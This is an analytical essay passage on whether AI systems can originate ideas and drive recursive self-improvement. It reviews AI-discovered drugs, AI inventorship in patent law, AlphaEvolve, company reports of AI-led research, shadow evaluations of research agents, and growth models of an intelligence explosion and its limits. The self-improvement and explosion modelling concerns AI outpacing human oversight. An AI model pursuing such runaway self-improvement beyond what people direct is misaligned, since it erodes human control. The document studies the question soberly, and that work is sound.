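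The phase 1 figure is hard to explain by luck alone. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as saying that about 70 per cent of drugs get through phase 1, which is higher than the historical rate. At 70 per cent, a group of 24 ordinary drugs would have at least 21 successes only about 4 per cent of the time. But the AI drugs may have been easier ones. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of the data comes from the companies themselves and that they use the label "AI-discovered" loosely.

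About 12 per cent of drug candidates win approval, a rate that has hardly changed in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. If the improvement in phase 1 success from 70 to 88 per cent is real, and success rates in the later phases stay the same, the approval rate would rise to about 15 per cent. That would be worth a great deal of money to the industry, but most candidates would still fail.

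The best evidence that AI can supply the biological idea behind a drug as well as the molecule is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's team describes using AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. If so, the choice of target can reasonably be called a creative insight, though people chose the disease.

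*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a phase 2 trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and its 71 patients were divided into four groups of about 18. The result is promising, though larger trials have overturned many results like it.

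Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for safety testing, which it announced in early 2021. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) says this work ordinarily takes three to four years. Phase 3 began in September 2026, according to *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* (Pacheco, 2026), and AIAIAI.FYI gives October 2029 as the expected date of the main results. AI therefore saved about two years at the start of a process that will take about ten even if everything goes well.

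The FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug by October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. In phase 3, about 70 per cent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 per cent on a placebo, and the FDA should decide early in 2027. But Nimbus chose a target that was already known, and found the molecule with physics simulations as well as machine learning. Its head of research says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Zasocitinib is therefore weak evidence that AI can originate ideas. Another drug has a better claim to originality, but it has three years of testing ahead of it.

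Other candidates have failed in ways that fit the distinction between molecule and biology. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that DSP-1181's developers dropped it even though it seemed safe in phase 1. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 had limited effect in patients. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

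Some companies now use AI to predict which trials will fail. According to KSL, the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials before the results came out, and five of the first six were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11 per cent of the time, so this proves little yet. A reliable forecaster would be more valuable than a faster molecule designer, because it would help evaluate drugs for the stage where most of the money is lost. Building one requires knowledge of human biology that may have to come from trials.

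### What patents measure

Patents are an imperfect measure of invention. Examiners ask whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person, which is close to the definition of creative insight used here. But applicants only have to explain in writing how to make the invention and rarely have to build it, so a patent is weak evidence that a design is feasible and no evidence that it is practical. Companies also take out patents to obstruct rivals, and keep some of their best methods secret. Whether an owner keeps paying the renewal fees is a better sign of value, but it takes years to find out.

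Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, made the best-known attempt to get an AI system recognised as an inventor. From 2018 he applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022 because American patent law requires an inventor to be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about British law in 2023. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether inventions are new.

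None of these decisions tested what DABUS could do. The UK court assumed that Thaler's account of how the inventions arose was true, and considered only whom the law allows an applicant to name as the inventor. A court could accept that a machine had come up with an invention and still refuse the patent.

Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance of November 2025, a person must still have conceived the invention, meaning that he or she formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention. The office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and nobody can validly patent an invention that only an AI system conceived. The office also withdrew its 2024 guidance, which had applied a test for joint inventors to people working with AI.

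This rule gives applicants a reason to play down the AI's role. A biotechnology company looking for investors has the opposite incentive, so it might credit the same molecule to human inventors in its patent and to AI in its press release.

AI-assisted patents are very difficult to count because applicants do not routinely have to say which tools they used. Searching patents for mentions of AI tools would therefore not give a reliable count. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 54,000 inventions in generative AI between 2014 and 2023, but these are inventions about AI. The count would include a new kind of language model that people devised without AI's help, but not a hinge that a chatbot designed.

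### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, one paper seemed to settle much of this for physical products. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large company that had given an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product prototypes. Prominent economists praised the paper and newspapers reported it widely.

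In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing student privacy. The paper's figures can no longer be used as evidence, although articles published before the announcement still contain them.

No study of comparable scope has replaced it. The best remaining evidence comes from software, which is unusually easy to distribute, and from medicines, which need approval that is difficult to get. Most technologies, such as pumps and batteries, are harder to bring to market than software but easier than medicines. To study these, researchers would need a manufacturer willing to give an AI tool to some teams before others and let outsiders track whether customers buy the resulting designs.

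### Lasting limits or a delay

The gap between AI output and products in use may be temporary. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, after firms had retrained staff and reorganised their work. Electric motors had taken even longer to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David found that factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the building, around forty years after Edison opened his Pearl Street power station.

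Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. While a firm reorganises, it spends time and money on new methods that the statistics don't count as output, so its measured productivity may fall before it rises.

He and colleagues see the same pattern in their software company, where the gains grew over nine months and came with a new way of reviewing code. But better AI models also came out during that time, and the data could not separate the two causes. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growing effect of interactive agents mainly to better models, because the effect of autocomplete did not grow in the same way when the underlying model stayed the same. If they are right, the gains are growing more because the tools can do more of the job than because firms are learning to use them.

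The reviewing bottleneck in software looks temporary, since one company worked around much of it within months. Users' limited attention looks more lasting, because people can try only so many apps, however software firms are organised. A drug trial that follows patients for a year also has to take at least that long, though better forecasts could reduce the number of trials that fail. The low success rate in phase 2 is harder to classify as temporary or lasting, because it comes from ignorance about disease. If AI can supply the missing insight, the rate should rise.

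The delay explanation can excuse any disappointing result for decades unless it includes a date by which effects should appear. For software, two or three years should be long enough to see whether total use of new apps starts to rise. Drugs take longer, because a molecule that an AI system designed in 2026 is unlikely to have phase 2 results before about 2030.

These limits also matter less for the narrow version of premise 2, which concerns AI software alone. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI tools doesn't have to attract customers in an app store or recruit patients, because it is its own first user. It still has to review the work and decide which improvements are worth trying.

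## AI research done by AI: who supplies the ideas

AI developers use AI systems for much of the programming in their own research. This alone does not establish Premise 3, that AI is one of the technologies that AI ideas improve, because people may still supply every idea in a company's code even if AI systems write all of it.

A research project has several steps, and AI systems are much better at some than at others. Suppose a researcher wants to make training cheaper (the problem) and suspects that a model could skip some of its calculations on easy words (the hypothesis). The researcher writes the code, runs experiments on a small model, judges whether the saving is real, and finally tries the method on a full-size model. In late 2026, AI systems contribute roughly as follows:

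| Step | What current systems do |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Mostly work on problems that people give them |
| Forming a hypothesis | Propose sensible first ideas, but struggle to find better ones when those fail |
| Coding | Write and debug most of the code, and sometimes all of it |
| Running experiments | Run hundreds without help, though often on too little data |
| Judging results | Do well with an evaluator; without one, notice faults but misjudge which are serious |
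| Scaling up | Help to train larger models, while people set the priorities |

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an informal test that shows how easy the middle steps have become. Conitzer, a computer scientist, used an ordinary account to ask an AI system to train as large a language model as it could. The system did this from a single prompt with no real detail on how to proceed, then tried out improvements when he asked for them. The resulting model was poor, which is unsurprising given its small size. Conitzer concludes that AI can carry out many of the steps, which doesn't establish that it can introduce radically new ideas. But he adds that researchers sometimes find a good idea by trying many things, and a system that can do the middle steps on its own can try a lot of them.

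### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does this systematically. It is a generate-and-test search in which language models propose the candidates. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the search works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions of the program from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
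3. A language model proposes changes to the code. A fast model keeps up the number of proposals, and a slower, more capable one occasionally adds a better one.
4. The evaluator scores the new version, starting with easy tests so that faulty programs fail cheaply.
5. Promising versions go into the database, which preserves some variety as well as the highest scorers, and the cycle repeats.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory, and if a machine runs out of memory first, its remaining processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

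score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use similar shares of both resources. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 20 processors and 10 gigabytes free scores about −9, because the job would leave 18 processors free but only 2 gigabytes of memory. Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, which they measured after introducing it in all the data centres.

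AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on an AI chip. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. The work took days instead of the months engineers had previously needed. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Ord expects fast loops to reach this sort of limit.

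AlphaEvolve's first result in chip design was minor. It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, but other design software independently caught the same waste. In a later post, summarised in Feedbagel's *AlphaEvolve*, the AlphaEvolve team reported a counterintuitive circuit design that went straight into the chip. The team also reported new rules for what a cache (a small, fast memory) should keep, which took two days to find instead of months. The reported circuit design is a better candidate for creative insight than the removal of spare bits because it was counterintuitive.

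These gains are a working example of premise 3, since Gemini models proposed code that made Gemini cheaper to train. The loop also tends to strengthen itself somewhat, because Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with more capable language models. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals and gained nothing from larger models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. A generator that succeeds with far fewer candidates deserves more of the credit, although the two systems differ in other ways too. For now, Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say each round takes months.

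People still choose what AlphaEvolve works on and how to score the results, which can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Part of the insight may therefore go into the evaluator, but the search can also contribute some. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications. Nobody had found a comparable general method with fewer until AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. AlphaEvolve did this by rewriting a standard search program over 15 rounds of changes. Strassen's problem was old and the score was obvious, so the new ideas must have been in the search program.

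### What companies report about their own research

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which describes how much of its AI development it has delegated to its Claude models. According to figures from the publication reported by Fortune (2026), Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its codebase, and engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

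Neither figure measures who has the ideas. An engineer may think of a new training method and have Claude write all the code, or may write all the code for a method that Claude suggested. Eight times as much code also does not mean eight times as much progress. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, code output rose far more than the number of software releases.

Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to *The Research Loop*, a commentary on Anthropic's post, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. This is a large improvement in a useful skill, but the size of a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, and AlphaEvolve gained only 23 per cent on a kernel that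 experts had already tuned. The task also comes with a clear goal and a fast evaluator, so it tests coding and experimenting but not choosing a problem.

Two announcements in September 2026 came closer to measuring research as a whole. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure covers work that people still supervise, at a level of autonomy Anthropic calls AL4. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. If those models consistently overrate Claude's role, the rise since February is more reliable than the 26 per cent figure.

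OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. A system could therefore do very well by this definition without ever choosing a problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

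Each company designed its own measure, applied it to its own product and published the result while it had a commercial interest in impressing investors. The figures may be right, but outsiders can rarely check them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In July OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but OpenAI's 81-page report on the models' abilities and risks does not mention this work.

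### Agents with an open question

Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test and wanted it to have no score that the agents could optimize. Some developers had already submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted.

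The team therefore used a method it calls shadow evaluation. It took the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, gave it to an AI agent, and had the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

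The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and credits for renting chips. People intervened only to repair a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised the team's collaborators. Eleven of them had predicted whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine expected that they would.

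The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on data tables scored 1. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so a lack of initial ideas was not the problem. The personas paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark, and reported one minor result that interested the reviewer.

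The agents went wrong when their hypotheses did badly in early tests. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

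A small test can easily miss a good idea. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent. If an agent tries the old and new methods on 100 examples each, the improvement will be statistically significant only about 12 per cent of the time. With 4,000 examples each, it will be significant almost every time. An agent that tests its most ambitious idea first, on 100 examples, will probably discard it and move on to a duller one. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, and one reviewer remarked that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

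The evidence from these two papers is limited in several ways. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. No human researchers tried the same questions in six days, so nobody knows how people would have done in that time. Kirgis and colleagues answer that time and money did not hold the agents back, since both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

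A second run, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software on the question about data tables, had most of the same faults. It did find a realistic dataset, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly before it had a solution worth testing at larger scale. More capable models might do better. The agents in the main runs, which reasoned at length before acting, wrote better papers than agents in trial runs that didn't.

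The team also ran a small experiment that bears directly on premise 3. After the trial runs, it asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the scaffold around the agents so that they would stop making the same mistakes. Fable 5 showed the same poor judgement about evidence as the agents it was meant to improve. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and did not fix the main problems.

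### Research taste

AI agents have done much better on research questions that come with a score. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents reportedly beat human baselines, such as a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In another case, Wen and colleagues (2026) had agents work in parallel on how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. This problem matters in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents reportedly outperformed a limited human comparison, but people had first turned the problem into a score that the agents could raise, the performance of the trained model.

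The failures without a score have at least two possible explanations, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about them. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent gets stuck on an early conclusion. A developer could address lock-in by starting ten fresh agents that know nothing of the failed approaches and keeping the best result. This may not help if the agents lack creativity, because all ten may come up with much the same ideas, as Claude did when Si and colleagues asked it for thousands. The agents in the study could have started fresh copies of themselves but rarely did, so the remedy remains untested.

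Research taste also includes knowing which criticisms matter. The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many objections that the human experts later made. But it listed fatal objections alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. When one of the outside reviewing tools was more generous than the others, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

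Developers could perhaps train better research agents by using AI reviewers that reject bad papers as the missing evaluator. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, so somebody still has to check whether AI reviewers can recognise a good paper.

Chen and colleagues point out that even a reliable reviewer would leave open what deserves evaluation. They also describe "scientific amnesia", in which agents get better results from one project to the next without building up any knowledge of how to do research. Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar finding from researchers at Epoch AI, who let leading models keep notes on a complex board game and saw no improvement after 30 games. People seem to acquire taste by watching many projects succeed and fail, so systems that learn little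 from one project to the next are at a serious disadvantage.

Taste would matter less if agents could try every idea. They can do this only on small models, because a full-size training run takes months and a lot of money. This approach therefore depends on whether small tests predict what will work at large scale.

### Feasible and practical methods in AI

The distinction between feasible and practical technology also applies to AI methods. A training method that works on a small model is feasible, but it may be impractical for full-size models given the chips and budgets developers have.

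Small experiments can mislead researchers about what works at larger scale. In 2020 a team at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, studied how to divide additional computing between making a model larger and training it on more text, and recommended using most of it for size. In 2022 a Google DeepMind team found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge at larger ones. With the computing budgets of 2023, a developer who followed the older rule would have needed 3.7 times as much computing for the same result. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments.

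Other methods fail because they don't suit the available chips. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the basic ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time did calculations mainly one after another, while neural networks need a great many at once. They became practical only decades later, when researchers began using graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and which can do many calculations at once. Hooker describes how Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and how another team did the same a year later with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

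Hardware can also affect which neural network methods succeed. Suppose a method sets half of a network's numbers to zero without making it any less accurate. In principle, this removes half of the multiplications. But if the zeros are scattered at random, a chip that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at a time will still do every multiplication.

AI systems could reduce the lottery's effect by writing kernels that help unusual designs run well on existing chips, work of the sort AlphaEvolve does. But an evaluator that measures speed on today's chips will reject a design that would be excellent on a chip nobody has built. Designing such a chip usually takes years, and a manufacturer would want evidence that the method justifies the effort.

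Cost can also make a method impractical or limit its use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning at length before answering improves models as much as ten times the computing in pretraining would. The extra reasoning makes every answer more expensive, but developers adopted it because many users will pay more for a better answer. A method that gave the same gain at a thousand times the cost per answer would be just as feasible, but few people would use it.

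### Rare insights or many small improvements

The amount of creative insight premise 3 requires depends on where AI progress comes from. If it comes mostly from small improvements that an evaluator can recognise, systems like AlphaEvolve could drive it with little insight of their own. If it comes from a few major ideas, the weakness of current agents on open questions is a bigger obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research.

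Gundlach and colleagues looked for an answer in the history of language models. They compared methods by their compute-equivalent gain:

gain = computing the old method needs ÷ computing the new method needs for the same performance

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms gave a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various innovations. Most of the individual gains were below 1.5-fold. Together the innovations gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold that multiplying the separate gains would predict, because some of the improvements overlapped. Klainerman warns of this kind of problem with a more extreme analogy from research on the origin of life, where chemical reactions that work in isolation may fail in combination.

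The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, which can process all the words in a passage at once. This gain grows with scale. Suppose that, as computing C increases, the LSTM's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−α) and the Transformer's falls in proportion to C^(−β), where β is larger. Then:

gain ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

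If α/β were 0.75, for example, the gain would grow tenfold whenever computing grew 10,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to the Transformer produced a gain of about 77-fold with the computing budgets of 2017 and 352-fold with those of 2023. Chinchilla scaling multiplied the 2023 figure by 3.7, and everything else they included multiplied it by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which they use because the gains multiply, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88 per cent of the total.

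This is fairly strong evidence that a few ideas matter most, but it has gaps. The largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 are a long extrapolation. However, the two big changes still account for most of the gain if the estimated difference between α and β is wrong by a quarter in either direction. The total is smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and many small improvements might explain part of the shortfall. The study stops in 2023 and does not cover reinforcement learning. It measures only computing efficiency, so it misses methods that make training more reliable or models more useful.

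The two big changes also required different kinds of thinking. Chinchilla scaling came from careful measurement within an existing framework, and an AI agent with a large enough budget might well have found it. The Transformer is closer to Boden's transformational creativity, because its inventors dropped the assumption that a network for language should read words in order. But its central mechanism, attention, was already used as an addition to networks like the LSTM. The Transformer also won the hardware lottery, because graphics chips are good at processing many words at once.

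In principle, enough small improvements could replace a big idea. About 15 improvements, each with a 1.5-fold gain, would match the Transformer's factor of 352 if they multiplied perfectly. If they overlapped as much as the innovations in the experiment did, it would take about 22. But most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested or took from the literature had gains below 1.5-fold, even though these were well-known successes. If each gain were 1 per cent, like AlphaEvolve's reduction in Gemini's training time, it would take almost 600 improvements even with no overlap. AI systems might find hundreds of such improvements because they can search continuously, but nobody knows whether that many exist in any one type of network.

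How much insight AI systems need for premise 3 to hold depends on how much improvement someone has in mind. They already make AI cheaper to train and run, which they can do with good evaluators and very little insight. To repeat the gains of the decade before 2023, they would probably need another idea as important as the Transformer, unless small improvements prove far more plentiful than they have been.

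Progress measured this way also depends partly on spending. If a method's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power, a developer who uses the same method in ever larger training runs will appear to make steady algorithmic progress without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of similar models would show gains of 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs and none compared with ordinary Transformers. Growth models that extrapolate algorithmic progress may therefore attribute gains to researchers, human or artificial, that came from larger budgets.

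A good idea can also look bad at small scale. A hypothetical new type of network might need twice as much computing as a Transformer in a small test, but become relatively more efficient in proportion to C^0.25, where C is the amount of computing. It would catch up when computing had grown 16-fold, and would be five times as efficient after a 10,000-fold increase. An agent that screened ideas with one small test would reject it. A better agent would test several sizes and look at the trend, which takes more computing and can still mislead, as Kaplan's team found. Someone would then have to decide whether to risk a large training run on a method that had lost every comparison so far.

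## Models of self-improvement under practical limits

Premise 4 is that each round of self-improvement makes the next at least as large or as quick. Researchers examine this with growth models, which calculate what a few assumptions about how research works imply over many rounds. The results range from a brief spurt to an intelligence explosion, depending mostly on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

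### The growth equation

Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In the AI version, A is software efficiency, or how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by only 68 per cent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate of A falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles, if the number of researchers stays the same.

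Once AI systems do all the research, the labour L is the amount of computing multiplied by A. If the computing stays fixed, as Ord shows, the equation becomes:

rate of progress = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

When r is 1, every doubling of A takes the same amount of time. When r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.25. Each doubling then takes 2^(1 − r), or 84 per cent, of the time of the one before. If the first takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes 5.2 years, compared with 10 at a constant pace, and the curve reaches infinity after 6.3 years. If β is 1 and λ is unchanged, r is 0.75, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes almost 25 years.

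Few people, if any, take the infinity literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. Their curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 (*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). On that day, a little over eight billion people were alive. Population growth had started to slow within about a decade of their paper, which shows that a curve can fit the past very well and still fail soon afterwards.

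The equation also assumes premise 1, because it represents AI systems as full replacements for human researchers, including in having ideas, and accounts only for their number. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. He thinks it may understate what could happen, because AI systems could also become more intelligent. But it is an overstatement if they cannot supply the ideas.

### A fixed share of physical work

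Suppose a round of research takes 100 days, of which 80 go to thinking and programming and 20 to building and testing. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the round takes 28 days, so research is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the round takes 20.8 days. Even if that part took no time, building and testing would still take 20 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed fivefold.

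This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much extra processors can help. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang gives it as:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that can go faster and N is how many times faster it goes. As N grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p).

A fivefold limit on how much software progress can speed up may not be very reassuring. If AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, five years of progress in one year would make it 243 times as efficient. The limit is much tighter for a medicine that spends eight of its ten years of development in trials, because even infinitely fast thinking would only shorten development to eight years.

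The 20 days may not stay fixed either. An AI system could choose more informative tests or run several at once. Cutting the 20 days to 10 would raise the limit to tenfold, but someone would have to show that the shorter tests were still reliable.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if an AI system benefited from an improvement while it was still making it. In practice the system, or its developer, has to finish the round first. Ord rebuilt the model with separate rounds, each lasting one generation time. He proved that capability can become infinite by some date only if both of these conditions hold:

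1. The gains from successive rounds add up without limit.
2. The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.

The second condition requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time is fixed, capability stays finite however large the gains are. A system that started at 10 and squared its capability every round would reach 100 million after three rounds, but its capability would still be finite after any number of rounds.

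Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers work to double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. But if building new chips always takes at least three months, the time per doubling stops falling at the fourth doubling. Speed then rises sixteenfold every year but never becomes infinite.

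Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. Growth would speed up as AI took over more of the research and shortened the loop. It would settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once the loop couldn't get any shorter. Finally, it would level off, perhaps because the algorithms or chips were close to the best possible, or because the training data lacked something.

A few months of measurements would not be enough to tell whether capability was heading towards infinity. Capability that grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after would look explosive, yet it would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much the self-improvement loop was speeding up. He also warns that progress could be dangerous without becoming infinite,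 since a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

### Computing power and ideas

An AI system needs chips to test its ideas. Whether fast thinking can make up for a shortage of chips depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists often represent this with a formula like the following:

research effort = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose thinking and computing for experiments both start at 1, and thinking then increases a thousandfold while computing stays the same. If ρ is 0.5, the two are substitutes and research effort rises 266-fold. If ρ is −1, they are complements and research effort only doubles.

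In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies to estimate whether thinking and computing are substitutes or complements. They were substitutes in the basic model, but complements in another that allowed for experiments having to grow as the leading AI models do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, describes this evidence as inconclusive.

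How companies use their chips is consistent with either view. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and similar work. This suggests researchers would struggle without a lot of computing. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it evidently thinks the extra thinking AI can do is now worth some of its chips.

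A further difficulty is that some ideas become useful only with more computing, as the Transformer did. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Better algorithms would then raise capability only after new data centres increased T.

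They also suggest in reply that researchers may have found ideas that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have a stronger incentive to look for ideas that do not need more of it. This is plausible, but we cannot tell from past data how many such ideas exist.

AI companies can buy more chips with the revenue from better AI, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is slower because it requires building data centres. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

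### The novelty bottleneck

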